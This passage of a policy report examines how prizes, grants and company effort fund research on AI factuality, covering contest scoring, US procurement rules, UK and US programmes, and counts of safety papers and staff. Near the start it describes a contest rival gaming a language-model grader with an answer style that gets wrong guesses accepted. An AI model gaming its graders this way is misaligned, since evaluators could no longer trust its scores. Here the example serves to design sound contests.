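A minimum answer rate keeps a program from winning by never answering. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, a program that always abstained would have beaten all four unaided models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment. But a minimum that is too high forces models to guess. If the foundation required answers to 80% of the questions, the honest entrant would have to answer 200 more. It would gain 40 points from correct guesses and lose 480 from wrong ones, so its score would fall from 1,120 to 680. The foundation should set the minimum after a pilot. It should also count a reply as an answer only if it is specific enough to be wrong, so that an entrant can't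 meet the minimum with replies like "the right dose depends on the patient."

**Independent grading.** Suppose the foundation uses a language model to grade the answers, and the rival finds a style that gets four fifths of its wrong guesses accepted. The grader would then accept 504 of the rival's 600 guesses, including all 120 correct ones and 384 of the 480 wrong ones. The rival would gain 504 points, lose 288 for the 96 rejected guesses, and win. Experts could prevent this by grading every answer that entrants dispute and a random sample of the rest, without knowing who wrote the sampled answers. Abouzaid and Srivastava (2026) offer a model for open grading in *First Proof Second Batch*. They tested AI systems on ten research problems in mathematics and published the human solutions, the AI solutions and the referees' reports. Refereeing every answer would cost too much in a contest with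 2,000 questions and many entrants, but the foundation could still publish the whole record afterwards.

Banning all search during testing would reward models that memorise more, while open access to the web would reward good search and might leak the hidden questions to outside companies. An offline library avoids both problems and resembles how a hospital might use such a model. The rules should also fix the computing budget and the software around the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, with no change to the model itself, did far better when the software kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories.

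The foundation must also decide when to pay. If it pays only for a very high score, it may pay nobody and discourage teams that made progress. If it always pays the best entrant, it may reward a poor model. ARC Prize and AIMO Prize do both, guaranteeing small awards and offering a large one for reaching a threshold. In ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the $275,000 grand prize for 2026 goes to the best written account of a solution, and a separate $150,000 bonus goes to the first system to reach 85%. Rewarding good explanations helps other researchers copy a method, but it makes the award depend on judges' opinions again.

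Requiring winners to publish their methods does more for the public, since every developer can then use them, but it excludes some of the best entrants. In the 2024 ARC contest, a team called MindsAI had the highest score, 55.5%, but won nothing because it chose not to publish its method. The first prize went to a team that scored 53.5%. The companies whose models millions of people use have the most to lose from publishing, and a promise to buy would probably motivate them more than a prize of a few hundred thousand dollars.

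### The US rule on "truth-seeking" models

The US government already makes truthfulness a condition of buying language models. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed in July 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only models that follow two principles. Under the first, "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", forbids developers to build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that distorts answers. If a vendor breaks these terms and does not correct the problem, the agency can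 end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

Under the Office of Management and Budget's December 2025 memorandum, M-26-04, vendors show compliance mainly with documents. An agency must ask for the rules on acceptable use, a summary of the model's training, risks and test results, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. It can ask for more, including details of how the developer trained and evaluated the model. The memorandum gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. That month the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for the whole government, published a draft clause that would put the principles into contracts for AI products.

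Supporters can point out that the government, as a large customer, can set such a condition without paying extra. The requirement that models admit uncertainty is also close to what factuality researchers want, and vendors must now give officials documents that small buyers could not demand. But neither the order nor the memorandum sets a maximum error rate. If one model answers 5% of factual questions wrongly and another 20%, both vendors can comply by submitting the same kinds of documents. The rule therefore gives developers little reason to spend money on lowering their models' error rates.

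There is also a strong case against letting a government define truth for the models it buys. The order combines accuracy, which people can often check, with neutrality, which they disagree about. Officials could treat an answer they dislike as a breach, and a vendor with a valuable contract might change its model to please them before they complain. Since developers often sell similar models to everyone, such changes could reach private users too. Reynolds's worry that agencies would shape tests to suit their own interests applies more strongly here because the agency is also the customer.

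The government could avoid most of this problem by having outsiders write the questions. An agency that buys a model for benefits advice could ask an independent body to write questions about the published rules, and require vendors to report correct answers, errors and abstentions under stated scoring penalties. That would work for settled facts such as the income limit for a benefit. Disputed political questions would need a different approach, and may be better left out of a factuality requirement.

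### Whether money changes what researchers study

Even a well-designed prize has to persuade people to work on something they would not have worked on anyway. Kyle Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* (2020) studies how much this costs, using data from the US National Institutes of Health. The agency accepts proposals on topics that scientists choose, but it also issues calls for research on particular subjects. Myers compared the text of these calls with scientists' earlier work, and examined who applied and how much money was on offer. He found that it takes substantial funding to move a scientist even a small distance from an existing topic. The scientists who competed for the targeted grants also seemed to be more productive, which may more than offset the extra cost.

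His estimates rest on a model of how scientists choose between funding calls, and the scientists were biomedical researchers, who often have equipment and staff suited to one subject. An AI researcher might change topic more easily, since the same computers can train a model to abstain or to solve puzzles, but skills and reputation are harder to transfer. The finding suggests that a factuality prize will mainly attract people who already work on related topics, such as retrieval or uncertainty.

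In *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (2021), Jin, Ma and Uzzi examined more than 11,000 topics in 19 disciplines, comparing each topic associated with a prize with similar topics that had none. In the five to ten years after the prize, prizewinning topics produced 40% more papers and gained 37% more new researchers and 47% more star scientists than the matched topics. Growth was greater when the prize came with money, honoured recent work or belonged to a single discipline.

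These were mostly prizes for past achievements, such as medals, rather than offers to pay for a future result. The matching also cannot fully separate the effect of a prize from the committee's judgement. If committees are good at spotting topics that are about to grow, those topics would have outgrown their matches without any prize. The researchers found that funding did not account for the growth, but that does not rule out this explanation.

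AI contests provide more direct but weaker evidence. ARC Prize (2024) reported that at least seven well-funded start-ups had shifted their priorities to its puzzles, and that it had heard from several large laboratories that had started projects on them. The number of papers submitted to the contest rose from 47 in 2024 to 90 in 2025. These are the organiser's own observations, with no comparison group, and some entrants might have written similar papers without the contest. AIMO's first round drew 1,161 teams, and 392 of its participants had never entered a contest on the same platform before, but an entry may represent anything from a year's research to a weekend's work with somebody else's code.

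Prize money alone can hardly explain the attention ARC-AGI has received. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI all reported ARC-AGI scores with new models in 2025. The foundation's awards that year totalled less than $140,000, and these companies' models were not competing for them. The companies gained publicity from a score that other people recognised. A factuality prize might therefore influence large companies most by making its test well known, while the money matters more to students, universities and small firms.

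## How much governments and foundations spend on reliability

Most public and philanthropic money for reliability research goes out as grants, because prizes for truthful AI are rare. The total is hard to calculate because funders seldom record factuality as a separate purpose. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), for example, divides its AI budget by scientific field, which doesn't show how much goes to making models more truthful. Outsiders have had to estimate spending on factuality from grant descriptions.

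### What a sample of US grants contained

The most detailed US estimate is the Federation of American Scientists' review of 500 grants that the NSF's computing directorate made in fiscal years 2018 to 2022. All of these grants predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the estimate doesn't show current spending, and few of the grants can have concerned chatbots.

The analysts searched the NSF's online database for terms such as "machine learning" and "computer vision", which returned about 1,000 grants a year. They kept the search broad to avoid missing AI grants, so many results had little to do with AI. They then sorted a random 100 from each year by hand, leaving out those that were not about AI.

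| Main research direction | Share of the directorate's AI money | Change from 2018 to 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness and safety | About 6% | No clear trend |
| Interpretability | About 2% | No substantial growth |
| Fairness | About 2% | No clear trend |
| Privacy | Under 1% in 2018, over 6% in 2022 | Rose, mostly around 2020 |
| All four | 10–15% | No clear trend |

The analysts had no separate category for factuality. The closest was robustness, which meant dependable behaviour in unfamiliar conditions and under attack. Their example is a project to stop an image-recognition model from learning coincidental patterns. Factuality's share was probably well below 6%, unless the analysts counted much of the work on it under capabilities.

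The sample is also small for estimating such low shares. Suppose half of the 500 grants were about AI and all were the same size. A 6% share for robustness would then be 15 grants out of 250, and with sampling error alone, the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 10%. For interpretability, with five grants, the range would be from under 1% to nearly 5%. In a single year, one grant more or fewer would move a share by two percentage points. Real grants vary in size, which makes the estimates even less certain. The growth in privacy research is large enough to be credible, but the study can't show whether robustness funding rose or fell.

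The analysts also counted NSF programmes devoted to trustworthy AI, such as one on fairness. These came to about $20 million a year, or 2.5% of the nearly $800 million that the NSF spent on AI research. Trustworthy AI research made up a share several times larger in the sample, so general programmes must have funded most of it. A list of programmes with "safe" or "trustworthy" in their names will miss much of the relevant work, and the same is probably true for other funders.

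### US budgets since 2022

In fiscal year 2024, the NSF planned to spend $635.65 million on AI, including $342.18 million in its computing directorate. If the earlier shares still held, the directorate would have spent $34–51 million on the four trustworthy AI directions, including about $21 million on robustness and $7 million on interpretability. The true figures may be quite different, because hallucination became a much more prominent topic after 2022 and the NSF may count AI grants differently from the Federation of American Scientists.

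For fiscal year 2026, the NSF asked Congress for $655.23 million for AI, 3% more than in the 2024 plan. But the computing directorate's share fell by 17% to $284.54 million, while funding for biology rose from $20 million to $50 million and funding for geosciences rose from about $2 million to $24 million. Biologists and geoscientists mostly use AI to study other things, so the request would probably have moved money from research on AI itself, where most work on reliability takes place, to applications. Applied projects can still involve some factuality research, such as checking whether a model invents proteins.

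The increase for AI stood out in a request that would have cut the NSF severely. According to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*, the administration asked for $3.9 billion for the agency, and Congress enacted $8.75 billion. AI would have received about a sixth of the requested amount. The enacted total does not show how much the agency spent on AI, let alone on reliability. For fiscal year 2027 the administration asked for about $4.0 billion, but this is a poor guide to the agency's eventual budget, since Congress gave the NSF more than twice what the administration requested the year before.

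A similar problem affects the budget of NIST, the US standards agency. NIST houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main centre for testing advanced AI. ASME reports that NIST had about $1.85 billion for 2026 and that the administration requested about $800 million for 2027. The White House called this a cut of $993 million, or 54%. But the American Physical Society's APS News (2026) notes that the 2026 budget included hundreds of millions of dollars that Congress had added for projects unrelated to the agency. It describes the proposed cut as similar in size to the 28% cut proposed a year earlier. NIST also works on subjects such as fire safety and neutron research, so even a correct total would not show how much the AI centre receives.

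### Federal programmes for safe AI

The NSF ran an AI safety programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, with the philanthropies Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The call for proposals, NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), had deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. The NSF announced $10.9 million of awards for research on keeping systems, including generative AI, safe and resilient. The programme's web page is now marked "archived".

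This programme probably did little for factuality directly. According to its description, safety requires more than better accuracy, and the programme sought systems that withstand extreme events and ways of detecting abnormal behaviour. A method that warns a hospital when a model is given an unfamiliar kind of scan would fit well. The same method might also warn that a chatbot is about to guess, but only as a by-product.

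Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to the NSF, which would pass the money on to researchers through the programme. Some of the $10.9 million in awards that the government announced was therefore probably philanthropic money. Counting all $10.9 million as public funding and then adding $5 million from foundations would count part of it twice.

The Federation of American Scientists also noted that one of seven new NSF institutes, the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS), was devoted to trustworthy AI. In 2023 the NSF and NIST announced $20 million over five years for the institute, which is led by the University of Maryland. At about $4 million a year, this is larger than most single grants. But much of the institute's work studies how people come to trust AI systems and involves the public in designing them. That work is relevant to factuality mainly when people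 trust a system that is often wrong.

The NSF and the military research agency DARPA have a newer plan for a forum called AI Forge. In June 2026 they were asking universities to describe their AI expertise and computing facilities. This was a request for information, an early step in which an agency commits no money. According to Granted AI, a company that helps researchers apply for grants, a non-profit would run the forum, CAISI would be involved, and universities would receive grants of about $750,000 to $3 million for projects lasting up to a year. Subjects include interpretability, control of AI systems and resistance to attack. Recipients would have to share their results as open source, so companies could use them freely.

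### A British programme from purpose to award

A British programme launched in 2026 shows how a funder can advertise research on hallucination and then support something broader. On 4 March, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) announced a Fundamental AI Research Lab with up to £40 million over six years. DSIT's *Government to create new lab to keep UK in the fast lane* listed hallucinations, unreliable memory and unpredictable reasoning among the long-standing problems the research could address, and described future systems that would be far more accurate. Raia Hadsell, a vice-president of Google DeepMind, was to chair the panel assessing applications.

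UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funding agency, issued the formal call through its engineering and physical sciences council. The call, *Fundamental AI Research Lab*, set no research priorities beyond "novel fundamental AI development", on the grounds that useful ideas might come from many directions. The main criteria were the quality of the plan and the ability of the team, so an applicant could win without addressing hallucination.

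One condition may have discouraged factuality research. UKRI wanted work that was too early or too risky for AI companies to be pursuing already, and told applicants not to duplicate the companies' main interests. This follows the usual argument for public funding, but companies do work on reducing hallucinations, so an applicant proposing the same would have had to explain how their approach differed. A new theory of how models represent uncertainty would have fitted the call better than an improved method of checking citations.

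The timetable also favoured research that teams already had in mind. Applications closed on 31 March, less than four weeks after the announcement, and interviews followed in mid-April. Myers found that changing topic is costly for scientists. With so little time and no required topic, teams had little reason to build a new programme around hallucinations.

On 23 June the UK government announced two winners instead of one and raised the maximum funding to £60 million. Its press release, *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper, more reliable*, focused mostly on cost and access. It promised more dependable AI but didn't mention hallucinations. Only David Barber of University College London, who heads one of the new laboratories, referred to false answers, saying that many current systems still gave inaccurate responses.

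Barber leads the Science of Fundamental AI Research Lab (SOFAIR), which also involves Oxford, Cambridge and Edinburgh. It will look for alternatives to the few designs behind most current models, and for models that can run on widely available hardware. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers join landmark UK Initiative to build next-generation open-source AI* says the laboratory is responding to weaknesses in reasoning, explainability and "uncertainty awareness", which is close to calibration. SOFAIR is also building an open model to test its ideas. Mirella Lapata of the University of Edinburgh described its aims as AI that is more reliable, transparent and widely accessible.

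Oxford hosts the other laboratory, British Open-ended Learning and Discovery (BOLD), with UCL and Imperial College London. University of Oxford's *Oxford to host new UK AI Research Lab* (2026) sets out three lines of research:

- training methods that need less computing power, memory and energy, and make systems more stable;
- systems that work with people, including as "co-scientists" that suggest and test hypotheses;
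- robots that learn from limited data in the physical world.

None of these has factuality as its goal. A co-scientist that invents experimental results would be useless, so the second line will eventually have to address false statements. More stable training might also help. But BOLD could still meet its goals by building a cheaper model that hallucinated as often as today's models.

Factuality therefore remains mainly as one of SOFAIR's motives and is almost absent from BOLD's published plans. Neither laboratory has announced a target for reducing errors, though their summaries are short and detailed plans may contain more. The broader approach is still reasonable, because if present models hallucinate partly because of their design, a new design could achieve more than many small repairs. But the government would have no grounds for complaint if the new design were no more truthful, since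 it did not ask for more truthful AI.

UKRI has not yet committed the whole £60 million. The original call offered the winner a research grant of up to £6 million for the first 18 months, about £1.9 million for doctoral students, and up to £32 million more if it passed a review. For the two laboratories, UKRI planned to provide about £8 million each at first, together 27% of the announced total, and to release the rest after an assessment in autumn 2026. Ntumba nonetheless describes BOLD as a £30 million laboratory in the headline of *Imperial joins Oxford and UCL in BOLD*.

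If a third of SOFAIR's first £8 million went to uncertainty and accuracy, that would be about £2.7 million over 18 months. The one-third share is a guess, but it illustrates how little of the £60 million announced may go to factuality.

The government is also providing computing time, which the call set at up to 2 million hours a year on graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models. That equals about 230 chips running day and night. It is enough to test new ideas on small and medium-sized models, but not to find out whether a method still works on a model as large as the leading commercial ones.

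### The Alignment Project and ARIA

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced AI, runs a larger grant programme on a related subject. Its Alignment Project funds research on making AI systems act as their developers and users intend. According to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*, the programme had £27 million available in February 2026 for about 60 projects, an average of £450,000 each. Researchers can also receive computing time and advice from the institute's scientists.

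Some alignment research bears directly on truthfulness. Detecting deception in a model requires ways of telling what it "believes", and those could also expose answers that it gives without good grounds. But alignment research is mostly about systems that pursue the wrong goal, whereas many hallucinations, such as a wrong date for a battle, occur because the system lacks a fact. Probably only a small share of the £27 million concerns such errors.

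The British government shares the project's cost with other backers, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences, and public bodies in Canada and Australia. The companies' support weakens the claim that businesses will fund only research they can keep to themselves. However, their support is voluntary, and they could withdraw it when money is short.

UKRI and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government set up to fund high-risk research, are also backers. ARIA announced £59 million for its own Safeguarded AI programme, which aims to prove mathematically that an AI system will stay within set limits. Researchers write a model of the system's surroundings and a precise definition of what counts as safe, and software then checks the AI's proposed actions against both. This could suit a controller for an electricity grid, where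 engineers can state the safe limits in numbers. It is much harder to apply to a chatbot's answers about history, because nobody can write a complete mathematical description of what is true. ARIA's Scaling Trust programme concerns AI agents that deal with one another on people's behalf, which matters for reliability but has little to do with factual accuracy.

UKRI's wider plans include some work on explaining AI outputs. Its AI strategy has a budget of £1.6 billion for 2026 to 2030 and covers work from basic mathematics to business adoption. Innovate UK's *UKRI AI strategy makes bold choices where UK can lead the world* lists explainable AI first among the areas where the UK could lead. UKRI's *Next generation artificial intelligence (AI)* offers up to £482,000 per project for explainable AI from February 2027.

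### Europe and Singapore

The European Union supports reliability research mainly through Horizon Europe, its general research programme. Its calls for proposals often ask for "trustworthy" AI, a term that covers privacy, fairness and legal compliance as well as accuracy. One project, TrustLLM, received about €7 million over three years from late 2023 to build open language models, starting with the Germanic languages. This funding is hard to classify because it could count as spending on trustworthiness, capability or language policy. For example, training a good Icelandic model will make answers in Icelandic more accurate, because general models have been trained on little Icelandic text, but it will also give Icelandic speakers a more capable system.

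Singapore has publicly funded a similarly broad research centre. In 2022 its digital regulator and its National Research Foundation announced S$50 million for the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. The centre, which became the country's AI Safety Institute in 2024, began with technologies for sharing data safely and protecting privacy, and later took on testing AI models. The 2022 total is therefore a poor guide to how much Singapore now spends on truthful models. The institute's influence may also come from bringing others together, as it did for the *Singapore Consensus*, which cost far less than a laboratory.

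### Foundations

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has been one of the largest charitable funders of AI safety research. Evans's 2021 call for work on truthful and honest AI is the clearest case of a foundation explicitly asking for factuality research. Open Philanthropy's later calls had different priorities. In February 2025 it invited proposals for technical safety research and said it expected to spend about $40 million over five months. The 21 topics were mainly about detecting and preventing dangerous behaviour in advanced models, including deception of their overseers. Work on honesty could qualify, but a project to reduce invented references in medical summaries would not have fit well.

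A foundation that wants to prevent catastrophes has a good reason for this choice. It may also expect companies to deal with ordinary errors. If so, whether the choice is wise depends on how much those companies do.

Schmidt Sciences comes closer to funding factuality research with its 2026 interpretability pilot, although the pilot focuses on deception. Its 2026 calls for proposals give the size of individual grants, so calculating an annual budget also requires the number of projects funded. At the pilot's grant sizes, $10 million would fund between 10 and 33 projects.

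Foundations can also have influence through small grants, such as the $49,500 Open Philanthropy gave for the Inverse Scaling Prize. That amount is tiny compared with a national budget, so total spending is an imperfect measure of what foundations contribute.

### The programmes compared

The table lists the main programmes. The last column is a judgement based on their stated aims. "Some" means that getting models to be truthful or to abstain when they should is an evident part of the work, and "little" means that it would mostly be a by-product. Giving a percentage would require a review of individual grants.

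| Programme | Amount | Years | Status of the money | Stated aim | Share plausibly about factuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, all AI | $635.65 million | Fiscal year 2024 | Planned | AI research, education and use | Unknown |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (US) | $10.9 million | Calls in 2023 and 2024 | Awarded | Systems with a high assurance of safety | Little |
| TRAILS (US) | $20 million | Five years from 2023 | Awarded | Trustworthy AI in law and society | Little |
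| AI Forge (US) | $750,000–3 million per project | From 2026 | Proposed | Interpretability, control and resistance to attack | Little |
| SOFAIR (UK) | About £8 million at first | From 2026 | Awarded, with more after a review | New designs for open models | Some |
| BOLD (UK) | About £8 million at first | From 2026 | Awarded, with more after a review | New ways for AI to learn | Little |
| Alignment Project (UK and partners) | £27 million | Announced in 2026 | Available for about 60 projects | AI that acts as intended | Little |
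| Safeguarded AI (UK) | £59 million | From 2024 | Announced | Mathematical guarantees of safety | Little |
| TrustLLM (EU) | About €7 million | 2023–2026 | Awarded | Open models for European languages | Some |
| Digital Trust Centre (Singapore) | S$50 million | From 2022 | Announced | Data sharing, privacy and AI testing | Little |
| Coefficient Giving's safety call | About $40 million | 2025 | Planned | Preventing dangerous behaviour in advanced models | Little |
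| Schmidt Sciences' interpretability pilot | $300,000–1 million per project | 2026 | Offered | Detecting deception and improving truthfulness | Some |

No programme in the table has factuality as its main purpose, so supporters of public and philanthropic funding can fairly say that these funders set little money aside for it. This does not show that too little research takes place, because general grants pay for some factuality work, as the NSF sample suggests, and companies pay for more. A funder would still need to find work that neither general grants nor companies already support.

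The amounts in the table are not comparable, because some are announced sums and others are awards, and none is a record of money spent. An announced sum is usually a ceiling, and the funder may later reduce it or attach conditions. An award commits money to particular researchers, who spend it over several years. The announced sum for the British laboratories was £40 million in March and £60 million in June, but their awards came to only about £16 million, and they can have spent very little of that by the summer.

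These amounts also can't be added together, even after conversion to one currency, because some of them overlap. The £60 million for SOFAIR and BOLD is part of UKRI's £1.6 billion. UKRI, ARIA and Schmidt Sciences all support the Alignment Project, so some of its £27 million may also be counted in their totals. According to the NSF's AI budget, its figures may overlap with those for other topics. The budget may also include part of the funding for TRAILS, to which NIST contributes as well.

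## How much research effort goes to reliability

Companies may do much of the factuality research that governments and foundations do not fund, but they rarely publish what they spend on it. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* gives Google DeepMind's reported spending for 2024 as £1.3 billion. That figure covers the whole laboratory and leaves out most of the real cost, such as the computing for its Gemini models. Outsiders therefore count papers, staff, or the computing power that companies say they use for safety instead.

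All three measures can miss work on products. Suppose ten engineers spend a year training a chatbot to say "I don't know" more often, and their employer mentions the improvement in a launch announcement but publishes no paper. A count of papers would leave out their work. A count of safety staff would probably leave out the engineers because they belong to a product team, and the company may record their computing time as product development. Such work could be a large part of all factuality research, since companies advertise lower error rates to customers.

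The measures also misstate the effort behind the work they do record. A count of papers gives a short note the same weight as a two-year project. Shares of computing power understate the effort in research that mainly needs people. For example, writing and checking a thousand factual questions takes many hours but almost no computing.

### Papers from five companies and six universities

The most informative count on hallucinations comes from Strauss and colleagues, who compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington). They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classed 1,178 (12%) as research on safety and reliability.

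To find the papers, they searched a research database for titles and abstracts with terms such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer", and added work from OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites. They kept papers that used at least one of about two dozen words, including "safety", "evaluation" and "trust". An OpenAI model checked this selection and rejected about two thirds of it. A language model sorted the remaining papers into eight categories, such as alignment and interpretability. There was no category for factuality, so a paper on hallucination could have ended up under alignment, under testing and evaluation, or elsewhere.

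Strauss and colleagues ran a separate keyword search for hallucinations and other topics they considered high-stakes. Only 4% of the company papers (67 of 1,527) and 6% of the university papers (217 of 3,578) matched any of these topics. These are percentages of all generative AI papers, including those unrelated to safety. The totals are lower than the raw counts because Strauss and colleagues credited each institution with its share of a paper's authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI.

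The totals used to calculate these shares may be somewhat too large. The paper lists "all generative AI" papers and safety papers in separate rows and adds them to get its totals. If the first row already includes the safety papers, as its label suggests, the totals count them twice, and the correct shares are about 5% and 7%, which are still small.

| Topic of the keyword search | Company papers | University papers | Share also classed as safety and reliability |
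|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (hallucinations, factual errors, coding errors) | 24 | 28 | 55% |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 26% |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 18% |
| Misinformation, including spam and phishing | 8 | 53 | 38% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 15 | 85% |
| Flattery, persuasion and similar behaviour | 6 | 16 | 38% |
| Commercial uses, such as advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 | 28% |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 94% |

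(The columns add up to slightly more than 67 and 217, probably because a few papers matched two topics.)

Accuracy papers made up about 1.6% of the companies' published research and 0.8% of the universities', so the accuracy row does not fit Strauss and colleagues' conclusion that companies severely neglect these topics. The companies' higher share fits the view that customers' complaints about false answers give companies a reason to study accuracy. But companies lag far behind universities on misinformation and medicine, where the harm often falls on somebody other than the customer or where a mistake could bring a lawsuit.

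The row is still a rough measure of factuality research. The search terms were "hallucinations", "factual error" and a few similar phrases, so the search would have missed papers on truthfulness, calibration or abstention that used none of them, and included papers that mentioned hallucinations only in passing. The last column shows that 45% of the accuracy papers did not qualify as safety and reliability research, so any count limited to safety papers would miss nearly half of the accuracy work that Strauss and colleagues found.

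They also left out system cards, the documents in which companies report tests of a new model. Arb Research notes that OpenAI's system cards, which run to about 60 pages, now contain a large amount of the company's public safety work. Such documents often include factuality results, so the true share of company effort is probably higher than 1.6%, but nobody outside the companies can tell by how much.

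### Other counts of papers

Three other counts give very different shares, mainly because they define safety differently and compare it with different totals.

| What was counted | Period | What qualified as safety | Where work on false answers belongs | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI papers from five companies and six universities | January 2020 to March 2025 | Reducing harm or making models more reliable, before or after release | Partly inside, partly outside | 12% |
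| AI articles worldwide with English titles and abstracts | 2018–2023 | A very broad range of safety and security concerns | Probably partly inside | About 2% |
| Papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences | 2019–2026 | Risks from advanced AI and from systems that pursue the wrong goals | Outside, in a category of its own | 4.2% overall, 8.3% in 2026 |
| Publications listed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | 2016–2025 | Whatever a language model judged to be about safety from the title | Unclear | Trends only |

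The worldwide figure of 2% comes from *Still a drop in the bucket*, by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks scientific publications. ETO trained a model to recognise safety research and estimated that researchers had published about 45,000 safety articles in six years. The yearly number more than quadrupled between 2018 and 2023, but other AI research grew too. ETO's figure is lower than Strauss and colleagues' 12% partly because it is a share of all AI research, from robotics to image recognition, while theirs is a share of only generative AI research at eleven leading institutions.

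ETO's estimates also vary between editions. In the first edition, 30% of the 45,000 articles, or about 13,500, had an American author. ETO's later tables list only 11,829 for 2019 to 2024, although a later six-year period should contain more papers in a growing field. ETO has probably changed its data or its classification, so the difference between the editions is weak evidence of whether American researchers have turned toward or away from safety.

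The conference count shows the fastest growth. Of the 2,701 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2019, nine were about AI safety. In 2026, with NeurIPS still to come, 999 of 11,979 were. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract, and its instructions put "truthfulness, reliability and explainability" in a different class from safety, so a paper on reducing hallucinations would normally not be among the 999. The rise in safety's share from 0.3% to 8.3% is good evidence that the field can change direction within a few years, but not that more researchers study factuality. Interpretability was the largest safety topic, with 28% of the safety papers over the whole period.

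Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, examined the research that three companies choose to publicize. He collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, and had a Google model estimate from each title how likely the work was to be about safety. The share of safety work rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. Finke warns against comparing the companies' shares with one another, since an index may include minor papers while a blog may be reserved for major announcements. The margins of error also overlapped or nearly did.

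Readers of Finke's analysis pointed out that Anthropic publishes much of its safety research on a separate alignment blog, which he had not searched, so part of the apparent decline may come from where the company posts its work. Another reader argued that no one can answer the question from public sources, because the leading companies seldom publish research that makes their best models more capable.

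That kind of secrecy can raise safety's share of published papers without any change in the research. Suppose a company completes 100 capability projects and ten safety projects a year, and publishes all ten safety projects. If it publishes half of the capability projects, safety makes up 17% of its papers. If it later publishes only 20 of them, that share rises to 33%, though safety is still 9% of its projects. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and they mention competition as a possible reason. Companies could also withhold factuality research, since a method that cuts false answers helps sell the product. The direction of the bias is therefore less clear for factuality than for safety in general.

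### How many people work on safety

Staff counts avoid the problem of unpublished research but depend on knowing what employees do. *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, an opinion column in Mint, reports an estimate by Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI who worked full time on making AI safe and trustworthy. It found 373 among more than 11,000 employees, or a little over 3%. Arb Research reached similar figures from public information. Safety teams made up less than 5% of staff at one of the five companies it compared and less than 1% at another.

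OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic told the columnist that Glass.ai's numbers were too low, but none gave its own. Anthropic said that 119 was a serious underestimate of its safety staff because safety was part of the work of all its key teams. The objection is reasonable but hard to check, and a company could make it whatever its priorities were. Glass.ai had already tried to be generous by including people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in schemes that pay outsiders to report flaws.

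Estimates of how many people work on AI safety depend heavily on which teams are counted. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time staff across the industry work on what it calls iterative alignment, which means improving a model's behaviour by repeatedly adjusting its outputs. Most of them belong to post-training teams, which train a model further after it has learned from text. Counting them all as safety staff could more than double a total like Glass.ai's, although the two estimates cover different sets of companies. Post-training teams are also the most likely to teach a model to admit uncertainty, but they spend much of their time making it more useful in other ways.

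A low count of safety staff is therefore weak evidence that few people work on factuality. The people Glass.ai counted may not work on it either, because its definition of safety staff includes people who protect systems from attack or prevent chatbots from harming users' mental health. A company could hire many more people for these tasks without reducing its model's false statements.

### Promised and reported computing power

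OpenAI made the best-known promise of resources. In July 2023 it created a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to this work over four years.

Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* that the team never received anything close to that amount. He spoke to about half a dozen people who knew the team's work. They said that OpenAI gave it far less in the quarterly budget and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. In May 2024, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, announced they were leaving, OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 and moved the remaining staff elsewhere in the company.

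Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. But Leike had written publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute", which supports the sources' account. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike that safety work needed to keep up with each new model. They favoured testing models under development over theoretical work on future ones. Their reply implies that OpenAI had changed its approach to safety, but it does not explain why OpenAI had left the team short of computing power while its promise was still in effect.

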